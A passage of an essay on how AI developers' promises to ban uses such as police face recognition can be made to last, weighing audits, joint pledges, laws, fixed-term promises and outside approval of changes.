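Some of the protections are of little use without others. An auditor would find a private exception that thirty days' notice of policy changes would not reveal. But the auditor needs records that the developer has only if the model runs on the developer's own servers. The joint promise has the largest gap, because police forces can buy face recognition from specialist firms unconnected to the leading AI developers, and only a law covers those firms' customers too.

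The company's policy bans the practice for every customer in every country, but the company can waive or delete the ban. The European law is much harder to change, but it has exceptions and applies only within the EU. A developer that cares about the promise would do well to keep its own ban where the law is looser and to support a law where its own ban is easy to evade.

### The case against lasting promises

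Companies make these promises before they know what their models will do. Anthropic banned political advocacy in 2023 as a precaution, and the ban turned out to obstruct ordinary civic work. If the company had needed the consent of a trust, an auditor and several competitors to change the rule, the mistake would have lasted longer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for legislators: acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

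A lasting ban can also block uses that nearly everyone would support. If an abducted child may be in a railway station, a system that checks the faces of passers-by could save the child's life. An absolute ban would forbid this, and the developer would have to explain to the parents why keeping its promise to the public mattered more. But someone could use the same cameras and software to look for a protester the next day.

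The most serious objection is that nobody elected the developer. OpenAI raises this objection against itself in its principles, arguing that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Judge Katsas reasoned similarly about Anthropic and the Pentagon.

This objection is weaker than it sounds when only one company refuses to sell a service, because the government can buy it elsewhere or build its own system. A joint promise by every capable developer would best prevent the feared use, but it is also the hardest to defend on democratic grounds, because a handful of executives may then have overruled a parliament. A law with the same content avoids this problem because elected representatives made it and can repeal it.

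### Promises with an end date

Developers can answer much of this case by promising less than "never" and protecting the promise better. A promise could run for a fixed term, say five years, during which the developer could not change it alone. When the term ended, the developer would have to renew the ban or publicly explain why not. A mistaken ban would then bind the developer only until the end of the term, and people would know how long they could rely on the promise, as Fitbit's users in Europe do. The promise should not lapse unnoticed, because a developer could then end it by doing nothing.

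Exceptions need end dates even more than promises do, or they may become permanent, as the terrorism exception for American education surveys did. A developer that allowed face identification to find one missing child could limit the permission to that search and withdraw it afterwards.

Publishing the reasons for changing a promise would help outsiders distinguish correcting an error in the rule from giving in to a temptation to break it. A reason such as "The ban stops parents from writing to the council" identifies a fault that outsiders can check, whereas "The technology has evolved" would justify almost any change. The developer should publish its reasons before the decision, while critics can still affect it.

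Requiring an outside body to approve changes would slow them down within the term. Without outside approval, a ban's expected life is *g*/*q*, where *g* is the time between revisions and *q* is the chance that a revision removes the ban. If the outside body approves a share *a* of the company's proposed removals, the expected life becomes *g*/(*qa*). If it rejects half of them, the ban lasts twice as long on average, so the earlier estimate of four and a half years would become about nine.

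The gain depends on the approver's independence, so a government that wants an exception should not also approve it. Emil Michael, who demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. A court, or a regulator that does not answer to the customer, would be a better choice. It would also partly address the democratic objection, because the company would no longer make the final decision alone. In emergencies, the approver could follow the European rule and let urgent work begin at once, with a decision due within a day.

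A developer has an obvious reason to refuse these measures, since it would give up freedom that its competitors keep. It might accept them if customers or legislators rewarded the stronger promise. Otherwise, a developer that expects to want an exception will probably prefer to make its promise on a web page.
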